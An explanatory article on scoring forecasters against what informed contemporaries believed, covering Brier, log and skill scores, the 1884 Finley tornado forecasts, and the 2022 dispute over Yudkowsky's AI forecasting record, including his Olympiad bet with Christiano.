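# Scoring AI forecasters against what informed contemporaries believed

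## What it means to score a forecaster against contemporaries

Forecast evaluation scores people's predictions by comparing them with what later happened. Most methods use only the prediction and the outcome, but some also take account of what other people were predicting at the time. People who forecast the course of artificial intelligence (AI) often claim credit for having been right when others were wrong. How much credit they deserve depends partly on what the others believed, and on whether anyone can still find that out.

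Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Tom, each give a 90% chance to the same event, and it happens. Ruth made her forecast late, when everyone who followed the subject also said 90%. Tom made his some years earlier, when everyone else said 10%. If only the outcome counts, they did equally well. But Ruth told her listeners what anyone following the subject would have told them, while Tom gave his a much better forecast than they could have got elsewhere at the time.

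### The formulas

An outcome score compares a forecast only with what happened. Write p for the probability that the forecaster gave to the event, and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score, which takes its name from the US Weather Bureau's Glenn Brier, is the squared gap between them:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Ruth and Tom both score (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Lower is better, and a 90% forecast of an event that doesn't happen scores 0.81. The score for a series of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. The original version, from Brier's (1950) *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, both rain and no rain, so its scores for yes/no questions are double these.

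The log score uses the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

Log score = log₂(probability given to what happened)

Ruth and Tom both get a log score of log₂(0.9) = −0.15. Higher is better, and zero is perfect. Base-2 logarithms give scores in bits, so a forecaster who gave the outcome half as much probability as someone else scores one bit less. The Brier and log scores differ mainly in how they treat extreme confidence. The penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens is 1 on the Brier score and infinite on the log score.

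Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the score someone can expect from stating P while believing Q, with higher scores better. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) is at least as high as S(P, Q) for every P and Q. For the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who believes that rain has a 70% chance expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 from stating 70% and 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 from stating 100%. If the rule used the plain gap instead of the squared one, the honest answer would have an expected score of 0.42 and the exaggerated one 0.30, so forecasters would do better by exaggerating. Brier designed his score to avoid this kind of problem, because weather forecasters under earlier systems could score better by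 stating something other than what they thought.

Comparing a forecaster with anyone else requires a reference forecast. This might be a base rate (how often events of that kind happen), the median answer in a survey, or a market price. For claims of having been right when others were wrong, the natural reference is the contemporaneous consensus: the central view, with its spread, of a stated group at the date of the forecast. The relative score is then a subtraction:

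Relative score = forecaster's score − reference forecast's score, on the same question

Under the log score, the difference between the forecaster's score and the reference's is log₂(p/q) when the event happens, where p is the forecaster's probability and q is the reference's. Ruth gets log₂(0.9/0.9) = 0 bits and Tom gets log₂(0.9/0.1) = 3.17 bits. Under the Brier score, Ruth again gets zero and Tom gets 0.01 − 0.81 = −0.80, which is a large improvement because lower Brier scores are better.

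Had the event not happened, Tom would have scored log₂(0.1/0.9), or −3.17 bits, and Ruth would again have scored zero, as anyone who repeats the consensus always does. The relative score also doesn't reward people simply for being unusual. If 10% had been the right probability all along, forecasts like Tom's would lose about 2.5 bits each on average. Subtracting the reference preserves the incentive to be honest, provided that the forecaster can't influence the reference, because nothing Tom says then changes the amount subtracted.

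A skill score expresses the improvement over the reference as a share of the improvement that a perfect forecast would bring:

Skill score = (forecaster's score − reference's score) / (perfect score − reference's score)

A perfect Brier score is zero, so for Brier scores the formula shortens to 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the reference's. Ruth gets 1 − 0.01/0.01 = 0 and Tom gets 1 − 0.01/0.81 = 0.99. The maximum is 1, zero means no better than the reference, and a negative value means the reference did better. The same ratio works for errors in degrees. In an exercise from EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for weather forecasters, the standard forecast misses the temperature by 2 degrees on average and the forecaster has a skill score of 0.25, so the forecaster's average error is 1.5 degrees. The ratio is convenient for comparing records, but Gneiting and Raftery warn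 that it is generally not a proper scoring rule, even when the underlying score is.

### Where skill scores come from

Meteorologists worked out most of this because the weather is easier to predict in some places than in others. In a dry climate, a forecast of "no rain" is right nearly every day and takes no skill. The forecast-verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian research body, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, a forecast with high quality but little value. A raw score therefore reflects both the forecaster's skill and the predictability of the weather, so a forecaster in a desert can outscore a better one on a stormy coast.

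Evaluators usually compare each forecaster with a forecast that anyone could have made. Weather services mostly use climatology, the long-run average for the place and season, or persistence, which assumes that the latest conditions will continue. CAWCR defines accuracy as agreement with what happened, and skill as accuracy relative to such a reference forecast.

The need for a reference became obvious in 1884. That spring J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, predicted whether conditions favoured tornadoes in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. As Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*, 2,708 of Finley's 2,803 forecasts were correct, or 96.6%. Two months after Finley published these results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time, because tornadoes occurred on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions.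 Finley predicted 28 of those 51 and raised 72 false alarms.

Gilbert still credited Finley with some ability. He estimated that Finley would have predicted 100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 1.8, tornadoes correctly by guessing at random at the same rate, and he attributed the other 26 or so to "skill in inference". Subtracting the 1.8 from the number of cases as well gave Finley a score of 0.216 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

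Whether Finley had skill depends on the reference, so a skill score is incomplete without one. His skill score for correct forecasts is (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752) = −0.86 against a constant forecast of "no tornado". CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* reports a 36% improvement over random chance for the same 2,803 forecasts. Both figures are correct. A rule that never warns of a tornado is hard to beat on the percentage correct, but it is no use to anyone who wants to know when to take shelter.

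In 1889, H. H. Clayton argued that forecasts are valuable only if they succeed more often than a statement of well-known climatic facts would. He also found a fault in Gilbert's method that matters for scoring people's forecasts about AI. Gilbert had calculated how often forecasts would succeed by chance using the number of tornadoes in the same months Finley was forecasting, which nobody could have known beforehand. Clayton wanted to use frequencies from an earlier period.

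An example from Brier, who scored ten forecasts of rain or no rain, shows the size of the difference. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, but only someone who already knew the total could have picked 30%. Someone who took a figure of 20% from climate records would have scored 0.44. The skill score is 0.55 against the hindsight reference and 0.57 against the one available at the time. The gap is small here, but it always favors the hindsight reference, which is unfairly hard to beat because no constant forecast can have a better Brier score than the frequency that actually occurred.

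AI forecasting uses the same scoring arithmetic as meteorology, but it has no equivalent of climate records. There is no long-run average for how often a machine first beats the world's best players at a game, so the reference forecast usually has to come from what people believed at the time. EUMeTrain describes the usual standard forecast as one that takes no effort or knowledge to prepare. Informed contemporaries have put in both, so beating them is harder than beating climatology. The reference is also harder to establish, because weather services keep their observations, while most people who had a view about AI in 2005 or 2015 never wrote down a probability.

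### How the question reached AI

A dispute about Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this a live issue. On its page *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, MIRI calls him a founding researcher of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. His work spans more than twenty years and reached a wide public through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller he wrote with Nate Soares.

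In April 2022, the combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit probabilities, for when a weak form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive moved about five years closer. Yudkowsky, who had no forecasts of his own on Metaculus, wrote that being a slightly better reasoner means spending your life watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". In a separate exchange, he said he had done better than the economist Robin Hanson in their debate about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive.

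A pseudonymous writer objected. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, declines to say when, and takes credit after every fall in the market. The post, dated 20 May, sets four conditions for a track record:

- The forecaster registered the forecasts in advance.
- The wording is clear enough that people agree on whether the event happened.
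- The forecasts carry probabilities, so that others can check the forecaster's calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur.
- There are enough forecasts to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking.

Yudkowsky's remarks about Hanson fail at least the second and third of these. He had said that he avoided naming particular years because he thought doing so harmed clear thinking, and conceded only that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. We can infer from this where half of his probability lay, but not how he spread it.

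Numbers alone would not have settled the matter either. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano did agree on one bet, about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One of them gave it 16% and the other 8%. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave 16% scores log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit, more than one who gave 8%. In a comment under Jotto999's post, Christiano said he expected the result to be mostly noise, and he was surely right, because the bet covered only one question.

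Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, gave the most relevant reply. He first complained that Yudkowsky had never claimed a great track record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo then defended the remark about Hanson by describing what other people had thought a decade earlier. As he remembered it, some people at one end thought AGI would never come or never matter, the median view put it 50 to 100 years away, and Yudkowsky was at the other end, among those who thought it was important and coming sooner than people expected. Kokotajlo judged that, in hindsight, Yudkowsky's position looked closer to the truth. A month later, Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, called Yudkowsky's record "at best fairly mixed", and defenders again asked who else of that period had done better.

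This argument relies on a relative score but lacks the numbers to calculate one. Kokotajlo gives a rough q from memory, which he labels as his impression, and there is no p to compare it with. Zack M. Davis thought that some of Hanson's predictions had plainly failed, but he warned in the same discussion that rationalising why one's views were "less surprised" by events is not much harder than rationalising the views in the first place. Jotto999's post complained that Yudkowsky's silence prevented a fair comparison with the Metaculus forecasters he was criticising, so Jotto999 was not against comparison as such. By contrast, David Johnston did forecast on the AGI question, and reported that he had been at 2034 when the community was at 2042. Two dates give less information than two full probability distributions, but they do show that his forecast was eight years earlier than the community's.

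Yudkowsky answered that he had made a successful prediction after all. In April he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years, which implied that it would move again, and within a month it did. Eli Tyre replied that if the forecast had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said that he was only asking a question. Tyre's objection is about registration and ambiguity, which the four conditions cover.

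A commenter called artifex raised a different objection, that most Metaculus users would also have expected the median to drop by five years at some point within the next three years. Artifex put the probability of such a drop at 80% for the site's general AI question. With 80% as the reference, even a completely certain forecaster would have gained only log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits, about a tenth of what Tom scored. Jotto999's four conditions don't exclude forecasts that nearly everyone would make, such as a thousand dated, numerical, unambiguous forecasts of clear skies over the Sahara.

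## Deciding whether credit should depend on beating the consensus

The right way to score a forecaster depends on how the score will be used, and beating the consensus matters a great deal for some uses but very little for others. Someone who plans to use the forecaster's probabilities directly needs to know how often the events happen. Someone choosing between the forecaster and the consensus needs to know which did better where they disagreed. Others want to give credit for an idea, or to decide whom to pay or promote.

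### Adopting someone's probabilities

Suppose Ruth always repeats the consensus, and the consensus is good, so about nine in ten of the events it puts at 90% happen. Her relative score is zero on every question, yet anyone can safely act on her forecasts, just as television viewers can rely on a presenter who reads out the weather service's forecast. Her calibration and outcome score show that she is reliable, but her relative score doesn't.

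The opposite can happen too. Suppose the consensus gives 10% to each of 20 events, Tom gives each of them 90%, and 12 of them happen. Tom gains 3.17 bits relative to the consensus for each success and loses 3.17 for each failure, so he finishes 0.63 bits per question ahead. But the events he called 90% likely happened only 60% of the time. Anyone who trusted him and bought bets on all 20 at a price of 80% would have lost money.

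A single result can't establish that a forecaster's probabilities are reliable. The short post *What is a “Good” Prediction?* calls a prediction instrumentally good if believing it led to better behaviour, and epistemically good if it matched the true probability of the event. Someone who was certain which team would win an evenly matched game, and was right, made a prediction that was instrumentally good but epistemically bad. You can't tell from the final score that the teams were evenly matched. People who plan to reuse a forecaster's probabilities want epistemically good predictions, so they need to see many forecasts.

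How much a forecast's exact number matters depends on the decision. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave an example in the comments on Ben Garfinkel's 2022 post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. Preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity does little lasting good if AI wipes out humanity anyway, so a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe halves the value of that work. A 99.99% chance, which Shah had heard second-hand was Yudkowsky's estimate, divides the value by 10,000. Another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was about 95%, which would divide the value by 20. A funder who adopts one of these numbers needs it to be roughly right, whatever the forecaster's record against the consensus.

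Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued against relative scoring in a 2020 reply to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who used to bet and price prediction markets for a living. Mowshowitz had proposed several ways of testing predictions against market prices. Alexander answered that most people who make predictions aren't trying to beat a market, and that everyone except investors, gamblers and specialists can usually accept its price. He found predictions most valuable on questions that had no market, such as whether the coronavirus would become a pandemic, or whether he would be happier if he quit his job. Calibration is one of the few tests that still work for such questions.

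This is clearly right about the job, since nobody else has a forecast to compare. Questions about AI mostly fall in between, because few markets covered them in 2005 but informed people had views. Alexander himself used a comparison when he had one. After Mowshowitz criticised his December 2018 forecast of Joe Biden's chance of becoming the Democratic nominee as too low, Alexander pointed out that the market's estimate at the time was even lower. Calibration also has a weakness, because a forecaster can achieve it by stating the base rate every time, without any idea which events will happen.

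### Weighting one forecaster against another

Comparing a forecaster with the consensus is essential for deciding how far to move from prevailing opinion towards that forecaster's view. A deference weight is how much someone else's opinion should count in forming one's own, and it can be derived from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence.

Take two hypotheses: F, that the forecaster's probabilities are the right ones to use, and C, that the consensus probabilities are. After an outcome, the odds between them are:

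P(F | outcome) / P(C | outcome) = [P(F) / P(C)] × [P(outcome | F) / P(outcome | C)]

If F is true, the probability of the outcome is whatever the forecaster said it was. Call that p, and call the consensus probability of the same outcome q. If the two start with equal weight, P(F) / P(C) is 1 and the new odds are simply p/q. Each further question multiplies the odds by another ratio of the same kind:

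Odds after n questions = (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × … × (pₙ/qₙ)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log₂(odds) = log₂(p₁/q₁) + log₂(p₂/q₂) + … + log₂(pₙ/qₙ)

The right-hand side is the forecaster's total relative log score. If that total is R bits, the odds are 2^R to 1, and the forecaster's share of the weight is 2^R / (1 + 2^R).

A single success like Tom's, worth 3.17 bits, gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the weight. Ruth stays at even odds however many questions she answers, which does no harm because she and the consensus give the same number.

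Equal starting weights are generous to the forecaster. Someone who initially trusts the consensus 100 times as much needs log₂(100) = 6.64 bits of evidence before trusting both equally, and two successes like Tom's provide only 6.34. Multiplying the ratios also assumes either that the questions are unrelated or that the forecaster knew the earlier results when making each forecast. If ten forecasts made on the same day all depend on whether one method works, multiplying their ratios counts the same surprise ten times.

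A betting game produces the same weights. Tom and a follower of the consensus each start with $100 and bet all of it, dividing it between the outcomes according to the probabilities they assign. Tom puts $90 on yes and $10 on no, and his opponent does the reverse. They then share the $200 in proportion to their bets on the correct outcome. If the answer is yes, Tom collects $180, or 90% of the money. If the two had agreed, neither would have gained anything.

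Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested something similar in the comments under Garfinkel's post. Rival worldviews would bet on what is already known about the past, and their winnings would depend on both how correct they were and how much they disagreed with the others. Ngo thought this was too complicated to help in practice. That is surely true for whole worldviews, since nobody knows what odds each one would have offered.

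If two forecasters answer the same questions on the same dates, their log scores are enough to rank them, because subtracting the same consensus score from both leaves the gap between them unchanged. The consensus matters when they answer different questions or answer years apart, as AI forecasters usually do.

A high weight still doesn't make someone's numbers safe to adopt. Tom's 12 successes and 8 failures give him odds of 9¹²/9⁸ = 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, over the consensus. But a third candidate, who reads every 90% from Tom as 60%, has odds of (0.6/0.9)¹² × (0.4/0.1)⁸, or about 505 to 1, over Tom himself. This somewhat overstates the third candidate's advantage, because the 60% comes from the same 20 results. Still, it shows that Bayes' rule compares only the candidates it is given, so the winner of a two-way comparison may be the better of two bad forecasters.

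Ngo proposed treating Yudkowsky in roughly this way. Suppose a project's value depends on claims that Yudkowsky puts at 90% and everyone else puts at 10%. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence and then give it about 30% of the weight, for a combined probability of 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205. The project then looks about twice as good as it would if Yudkowsky's opinion were ignored. Ngo considered a factor of two small compared with the other uncertainties in funding decisions. Shah thought the weights mattered, because raising one person's weight from 10% to 20% could double the money and people going to that person's preferred projects.

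### Crediting people for ideas

Credit for an idea depends mainly on who had it first and whether it was good, and much less on how accurate the stated probability was. What contemporaries believed matters because an idea isn't original if everyone already holds it. Daniel Kokotajlo compared Yudkowsky to the physicist Leo Szilard, who wrongly predicted that the Nazis would win the war but recognised several years before anyone else that there would be an atomic bomb and that it would endanger humanity. A person who gives a 30% chance to a danger that everyone else puts at 1% may deserve thanks for the warning even if the danger never arrives.

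Claims to have been first need checking too. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, described *Superintelligence*, philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, as Yudkowsky's work "with the serial numbers filed off". Another commenter then cited a December 1998 mailing-list message in which Bostrom told Yudkowsky, who had been arguing that a superintelligent AI should choose its own morality, that an AI could be highly intelligent without being motivated to act morally. Someone else replied that the book's chapter on how fast AI might improve uses many of Yudkowsky's terms and arguments. On this evidence, both men deserve credit for different ideas.

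### Rewarding forecasters

Paying someone for forecasts makes sense only if they improve on what is available for free. In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, Alexander (2022) describes experts who fail this test. A security guard ignores every noise, assuming it is the wind. A futurist dismisses every claim that some invention will change the world. Both are right about 99.9% of the time, and Alexander argues that a rock with the rule written on it could replace either of them.

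In another story, a queen rules an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Some of her volcano experts are honest and occasionally report worrying signs. The rest belong to a secret cult that consults a rock and always tells her not to worry. The queen punishes the honest experts when an alarm proves false, which rewards the cult members for forecasts that add no information.

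Scoring everyone against the 1 in 1,000 base rate would have kept that punishment small. A cultist who says 0% gains log₂(1/0.999), or 0.0014 bits, in each year without an eruption. An honest expert who says 5% after seeing strange lava loses 0.07 bits if nothing happens, but gains log₂(0.05/0.001), or 5.64 bits, if the volcano erupts. Such warnings break even if an eruption follows about one in 79 of them.

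Mowshowitz, in *Rock is Strong*, disputed Alexander's claim that the dismissive futurist would end up with the best score. He argued that unlikely things happen, such as the rise of cryptocurrency, and that a forecaster who gave them almost no chance loses heavily when they do. This is true of the log score, but the Brier score penalizes such misses much less. If 1% of predicted changes come about, always saying 0% gives an average Brier score of 0.01, and always saying 1% gives 0.0099. An outcome score would therefore reveal the futurist's overconfidence only if it penalized extreme confidence severely and the record were long enough to include a surprise.

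Alexander's argument supports comparing a forecaster with a simple rule rather than with the consensus. In the essay, everyone except the futurist occasionally falls for a scam or a fad, so the futurist would beat a consensus of other futurists and get a bonus from any employer who used that consensus as the reference. An employer who doesn't want to pay for forecasts that a simple rule could produce has to use that rule as the reference.

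Alexander also warns that several experts who repeat the same rule can look like independent confirmation of it. A listener who treats Ruth and the consensus as separate sources is counting the same source twice. That is a reason to give her no extra weight, even though her numbers are good, but not always a reason to stop paying her, because people also pay experts for things other than forecasts. As Mowshowitz points out, a guard who never investigates anything may still deter robbers by sitting where they can see him.

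### The 2022 dispute over Yudkowsky's record

People disagreed about Garfinkel's post partly because they wanted to use Yudkowsky's record for different purposes. Garfinkel was concerned with probabilities. Yudkowsky had begun to say that AI with the wrong goals was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel argued that readers should give this estimate no more weight than one from any other smart person who had spent a lot of time on the subject.

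Garfinkel's two clearest examples were old, and he considered the 2008 debate with Hanson more disputable. In 1999, Yudkowsky, then about 20, guessed that nanotechnology capable of destroying the planet would arrive by 2010. In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. One defender replied that Yudkowsky had disowned his views from that period long ago. Another commenter answered that disowning a bad prediction doesn't remove it from the record. That is correct, but a forecaster who has visibly learned from a mistake is less likely to repeat it.

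Garfinkel had described his examples as cherry-picked. Reflecting on the post later, he accepted that he should have explained how he found them, and should have either defended his conclusion about deference more fully or dropped it. He still held that being among the first to take an idea seriously doesn't make someone's predictions about it unusually reliable. For example, the first person to take the lab-leak theory of covid seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

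Garfinkel would defer somewhat more to pioneers because they have usually thought about their subject for longest. But they may also be attached to their theory, or may have believed it before the evidence justified it, since "one way to be early is to simply be excessively confident". A long record scored against the consensus would help separate insight from overconfidence, because forecasters with no special knowledge lose more than they gain by making reckless forecasts. A single famous success can't separate the two, so Garfinkel's suspicion of pioneers is reasonable when their reputation depends on one.

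Ngo objected that breaking new ground is very different from forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought most people with cleaner records had never made any big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but thought deferring to someone was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel replied that he didn't dispute Yudkowsky's originality, but that the community already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%.

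Ngo is right that nobody should prefer a blank record to a mixed one merely because it contains no errors. A relative score handles this fairly well, because people who only repeat the consensus get zero, and bold forecasters can come out ahead despite their misses. But the score has to count those misses, or no number of them could show that a pioneer's judgment was poor.

Kokotajlo explicitly compared Yudkowsky with his contemporaries, claiming that nobody was a better guide to advanced AI and its risks from about 2004 to 2014, and that Yudkowsky was probably still in the top ten afterwards. He later decided that Bostrom had probably been slightly better. He also called Yudkowsky overconfident, and advised readers to move towards Yudkowsky's probabilities without adopting them. These judgments are consistent, as Tom's 20 forecasts show. But being ahead of informed opinion in 2008 doesn't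 guarantee being ahead of it in 2022, when it already reflected many of Yudkowsky's arguments.

In a later comment, Kokotajlo put numbers on the comparison. A critic had listed as one of Yudkowsky's failures his 1999 statement that 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity. Kokotajlo guessed that this implied a probability of perhaps 15% for 2025 to 2030, the period Kokotajlo considered most likely. He thought almost everyone else in 1999 would have said 0%, and the more rational ones perhaps 1%. If such an AI does arrive in that period, Yudkowsky's 15% scores log₂(15), or 3.91, bits more than a 1% forecast. If it doesn't, his forecast scores 0.22 bits less.

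The same sentence from 1999 also predicted a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. If Yudkowsky meant an even chance, and his contemporaries would have said 1%, that miss lowers his score relative to theirs by 0.99 bits. He would still be well ahead if Kokotajlo is right about the rest. But Kokotajlo supplied Yudkowsky's probability, everyone else's probability and the expected outcome himself, so the calculation can't settle a disagreement with anyone who remembers 1999 differently.

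Ngo also cited the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can and fund much of the work on AI risk. The community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and Ngo considered this much more compelling than anything on Garfinkel's list. How strongly this shift supports Yudkowsky depends on how likely it would have been if he had been wrong. Suppose the shift had an 80% chance of happening if he was right. If it had only a 10% chance if he was wrong, it multiplies the odds that he was right by eight. If he was persuasive enough to make that chance 60%, it multiplies them by only 1.33.

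Persuasion probably explains much of the agreement with Yudkowsky about AI risk. Garfinkel observed that an essay Yudkowsky published in April 2022 had a large effect on people even though it contained no significant new arguments. Branwen argued, in Yudkowsky's favour, that the organisations whose researchers now worry about AI risk wouldn't exist without him. If that is true, those researchers' agreement with him is weak independent evidence that he is right.

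Good arguments persuade people partly because they are good, so the agreement is some evidence for them. That evidence is strongest when it comes from people who looked for objections. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw large grants for AI safety, at first publicly dismissed the risk. By Branwen's account, he assumed that AI experts had strong counter-arguments, then moved to San Francisco and discovered that they had barely thought about the risk. He could have found the counter-arguments he expected, so his change of mind is better evidence than the agreement of someone who came into the field through Yudkowsky's writing.

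However, even well-founded agreement is no substitute for an outcome. Garfinkel asked his readers to imagine someone who in 2020 gave a 50% chance to full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most people raised their own estimates, though they stayed much closer to 0% than to 50%. Garfinkel denied that this shift towards the 50% forecast made it well calibrated. The five years have since passed without such a war, so the forecast would score 0.97 bits worse than a consensus of, say, 2%.

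## Choosing whom to compare the forecaster with

The choice of contemporaries to compare a forecaster with can reverse the verdict. In November 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and two did in 2025. He did much better than superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting contests, who gave it about 2%. But he did much worse than early traders on a new betting site, who put it near 50%.

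### The possible references

The simplest reference is a rule that takes no judgment, such as a base rate or a trend line. A forecaster who beats it knows something that the past figures don't show. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual participants in a large 2022 tournament failed to beat either of two such rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, so the rules were hard to beat. Such rules are weaker references for breakthroughs. If no machine has ever won a particular contest, the no-change rule predicts that none will, and there may be no trend to continue.

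The public is easier to beat. A sample of educated members of the public trailed the median participant in that tournament by as much as the 3rd percentile trails the 50th. Beating them shows that a forecaster has followed the subject and can handle probabilities, but not much more. The summary *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the median member of the public ranked 22nd in October 2025 on ForecastBench, a running test of how well AI systems forecast, after ranking second a year earlier. AI systems were then still behind the best human forecasters, so whether they had beaten humans depended on which humans they were compared with.

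A forecaster who beats the median AI researcher has seen something that most of the field missed or discounted, but the median survey respondent may not represent the field, because researchers choose whether to respond. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents to one survey, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals. Half of them expected roughly human-level AI by 2030. Someone who expected it by 2032 would be a little cautious compared with these respondents, but might be radical compared with a broader sample of the field.

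Specialists in the technique are usually the hardest people to beat, because they know which experiments are under way and which have recently failed. Superforecasters generally know less about AI, but they have a record of turning patchy information into sensible probabilities. In an online conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that on machine learning he would generally beat a superforecaster without much experience of the area, and would very often lose to an expert in the particular domain (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021). If that is typical, a forecaster may beat superforecasters on an AI question just by knowing the field, but needs good judgment or good luck to beat specialists, who have better information.

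A market price, or the combined forecast on a site such as Metaculus, pools what many people know. Anyone who disagrees with a market can bet against it, so repeatedly beating a busy one is strong evidence of skill. Pooling makes any group harder to beat, so a forecaster can beat most members of a group and still lose to the group's median. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. A reader objected on these grounds to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, which compares a single AI model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters.

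Finally, a forecaster can be compared with a named opponent. This shows which of the two did better, but not how either compares with anyone else. In the same 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from very little play, had refuted Christiano's view that AI usually improves gradually in areas where many people are working. But the improvement then appeared to be about fourfold, in line with earlier years, and Google DeepMind published similar results almost immediately. Yudkowsky conceded that Christiano had won "a Bayes point". Christiano had also guessed that researchers who followed the area wouldn't be very surprised by EfficientZero. If he was right, most of them would also have done better than Yudkowsky on this question.

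### What makes a comparison fair

A fair reference forecaster answers the same question as the AI, on the same date and with the same information. The evaluator should choose the reference forecaster before knowing the result.

Questions that look the same can differ in important ways. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists a real-money market with about $1 million in trades. It would resolve "yes" if any AI won gold at the Olympiad by the end of 2025, but only if one of two named prize organisers showed that an AI had won its challenge. Traders bought "yes" shares for 0.1 cents, which implies a probability of 0.1%, presumably because they expected neither organiser to declare a winner. Anyone who took that price as the consensus on what AI could do would be badly wrong.

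In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several AI models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters' answers came from a single exercise in July 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although research has found that teams forecast better than individuals. Because the two groups answered at different times, the institute needs a statistical adjustment to compare them, and it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable as the superforecasters' answers age.

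Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work to clients, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its point about dates is still sound, but an old baseline only makes the comparison uncertain and doesn't show that superforecasters would win a new comparison. The company relies partly on its experience with clients to support that claim, and it admits this is a small sample.

Good Judgment also raised the problem of unequal information. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices that the testers showed it. A model that copies market prices will score almost the same as the market, but it could score much better than people who never saw the prices.

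An evaluator who chooses the comparison group after seeing the result can nearly always find one that did worse than the forecaster. Naming the group in advance prevents this, and a public bet is one way to do that.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which school students work on six problems over two days. During the November 2021 discussions, someone mentioned that the Metaculus forecast was about an 8% chance of an AI meeting a public challenge to win gold at the IMO by 2025. Yudkowsky replied that his own probability was at least 16%, and later described this as doubling a Metaculus forecast. Christiano began below 4%. After looking at past problems and medal thresholds, he moved to 8% for a gold medal and gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem.

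In February 2022, Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest could earn gold, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano asked him to state a higher number if he wanted more credit, because "at least 16%" didn't specify how much he would gain by winning. At 30%, for example, Yudkowsky would have gained 1.91 bits by winning and lost 0.39 otherwise. After emailing him, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

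The credit then followed from the log score:

If an AI won gold: log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

If none did: log₂(0.92/0.84) = 0.13, or about 1/8 of a bit, to Christiano

The possible gains are unequal because both men expected a year without a gold, so that outcome could do little to separate their scores. Even the full bit is less impressive than it looks, because the bet was unlikely to reveal much. If 16% was the right probability, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 = 0.05 bits. If 8% was right, Christiano could expect to gain 0.04. The better forecaster would have needed at least 20 such bets to expect a lead of one bit. Christiano wanted more bets, but when the two looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, they found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

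In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental system had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

The exact terms affect how much Yudkowsky won. He had originally spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", whereas Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a betting market about their disagreement, Christiano said he would probably have gone up to 10% if AI systems could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of that year. Yudkowsky's 16% scores 0.68 bits better than 10%, compared with two bits better than Christiano's original 4%.

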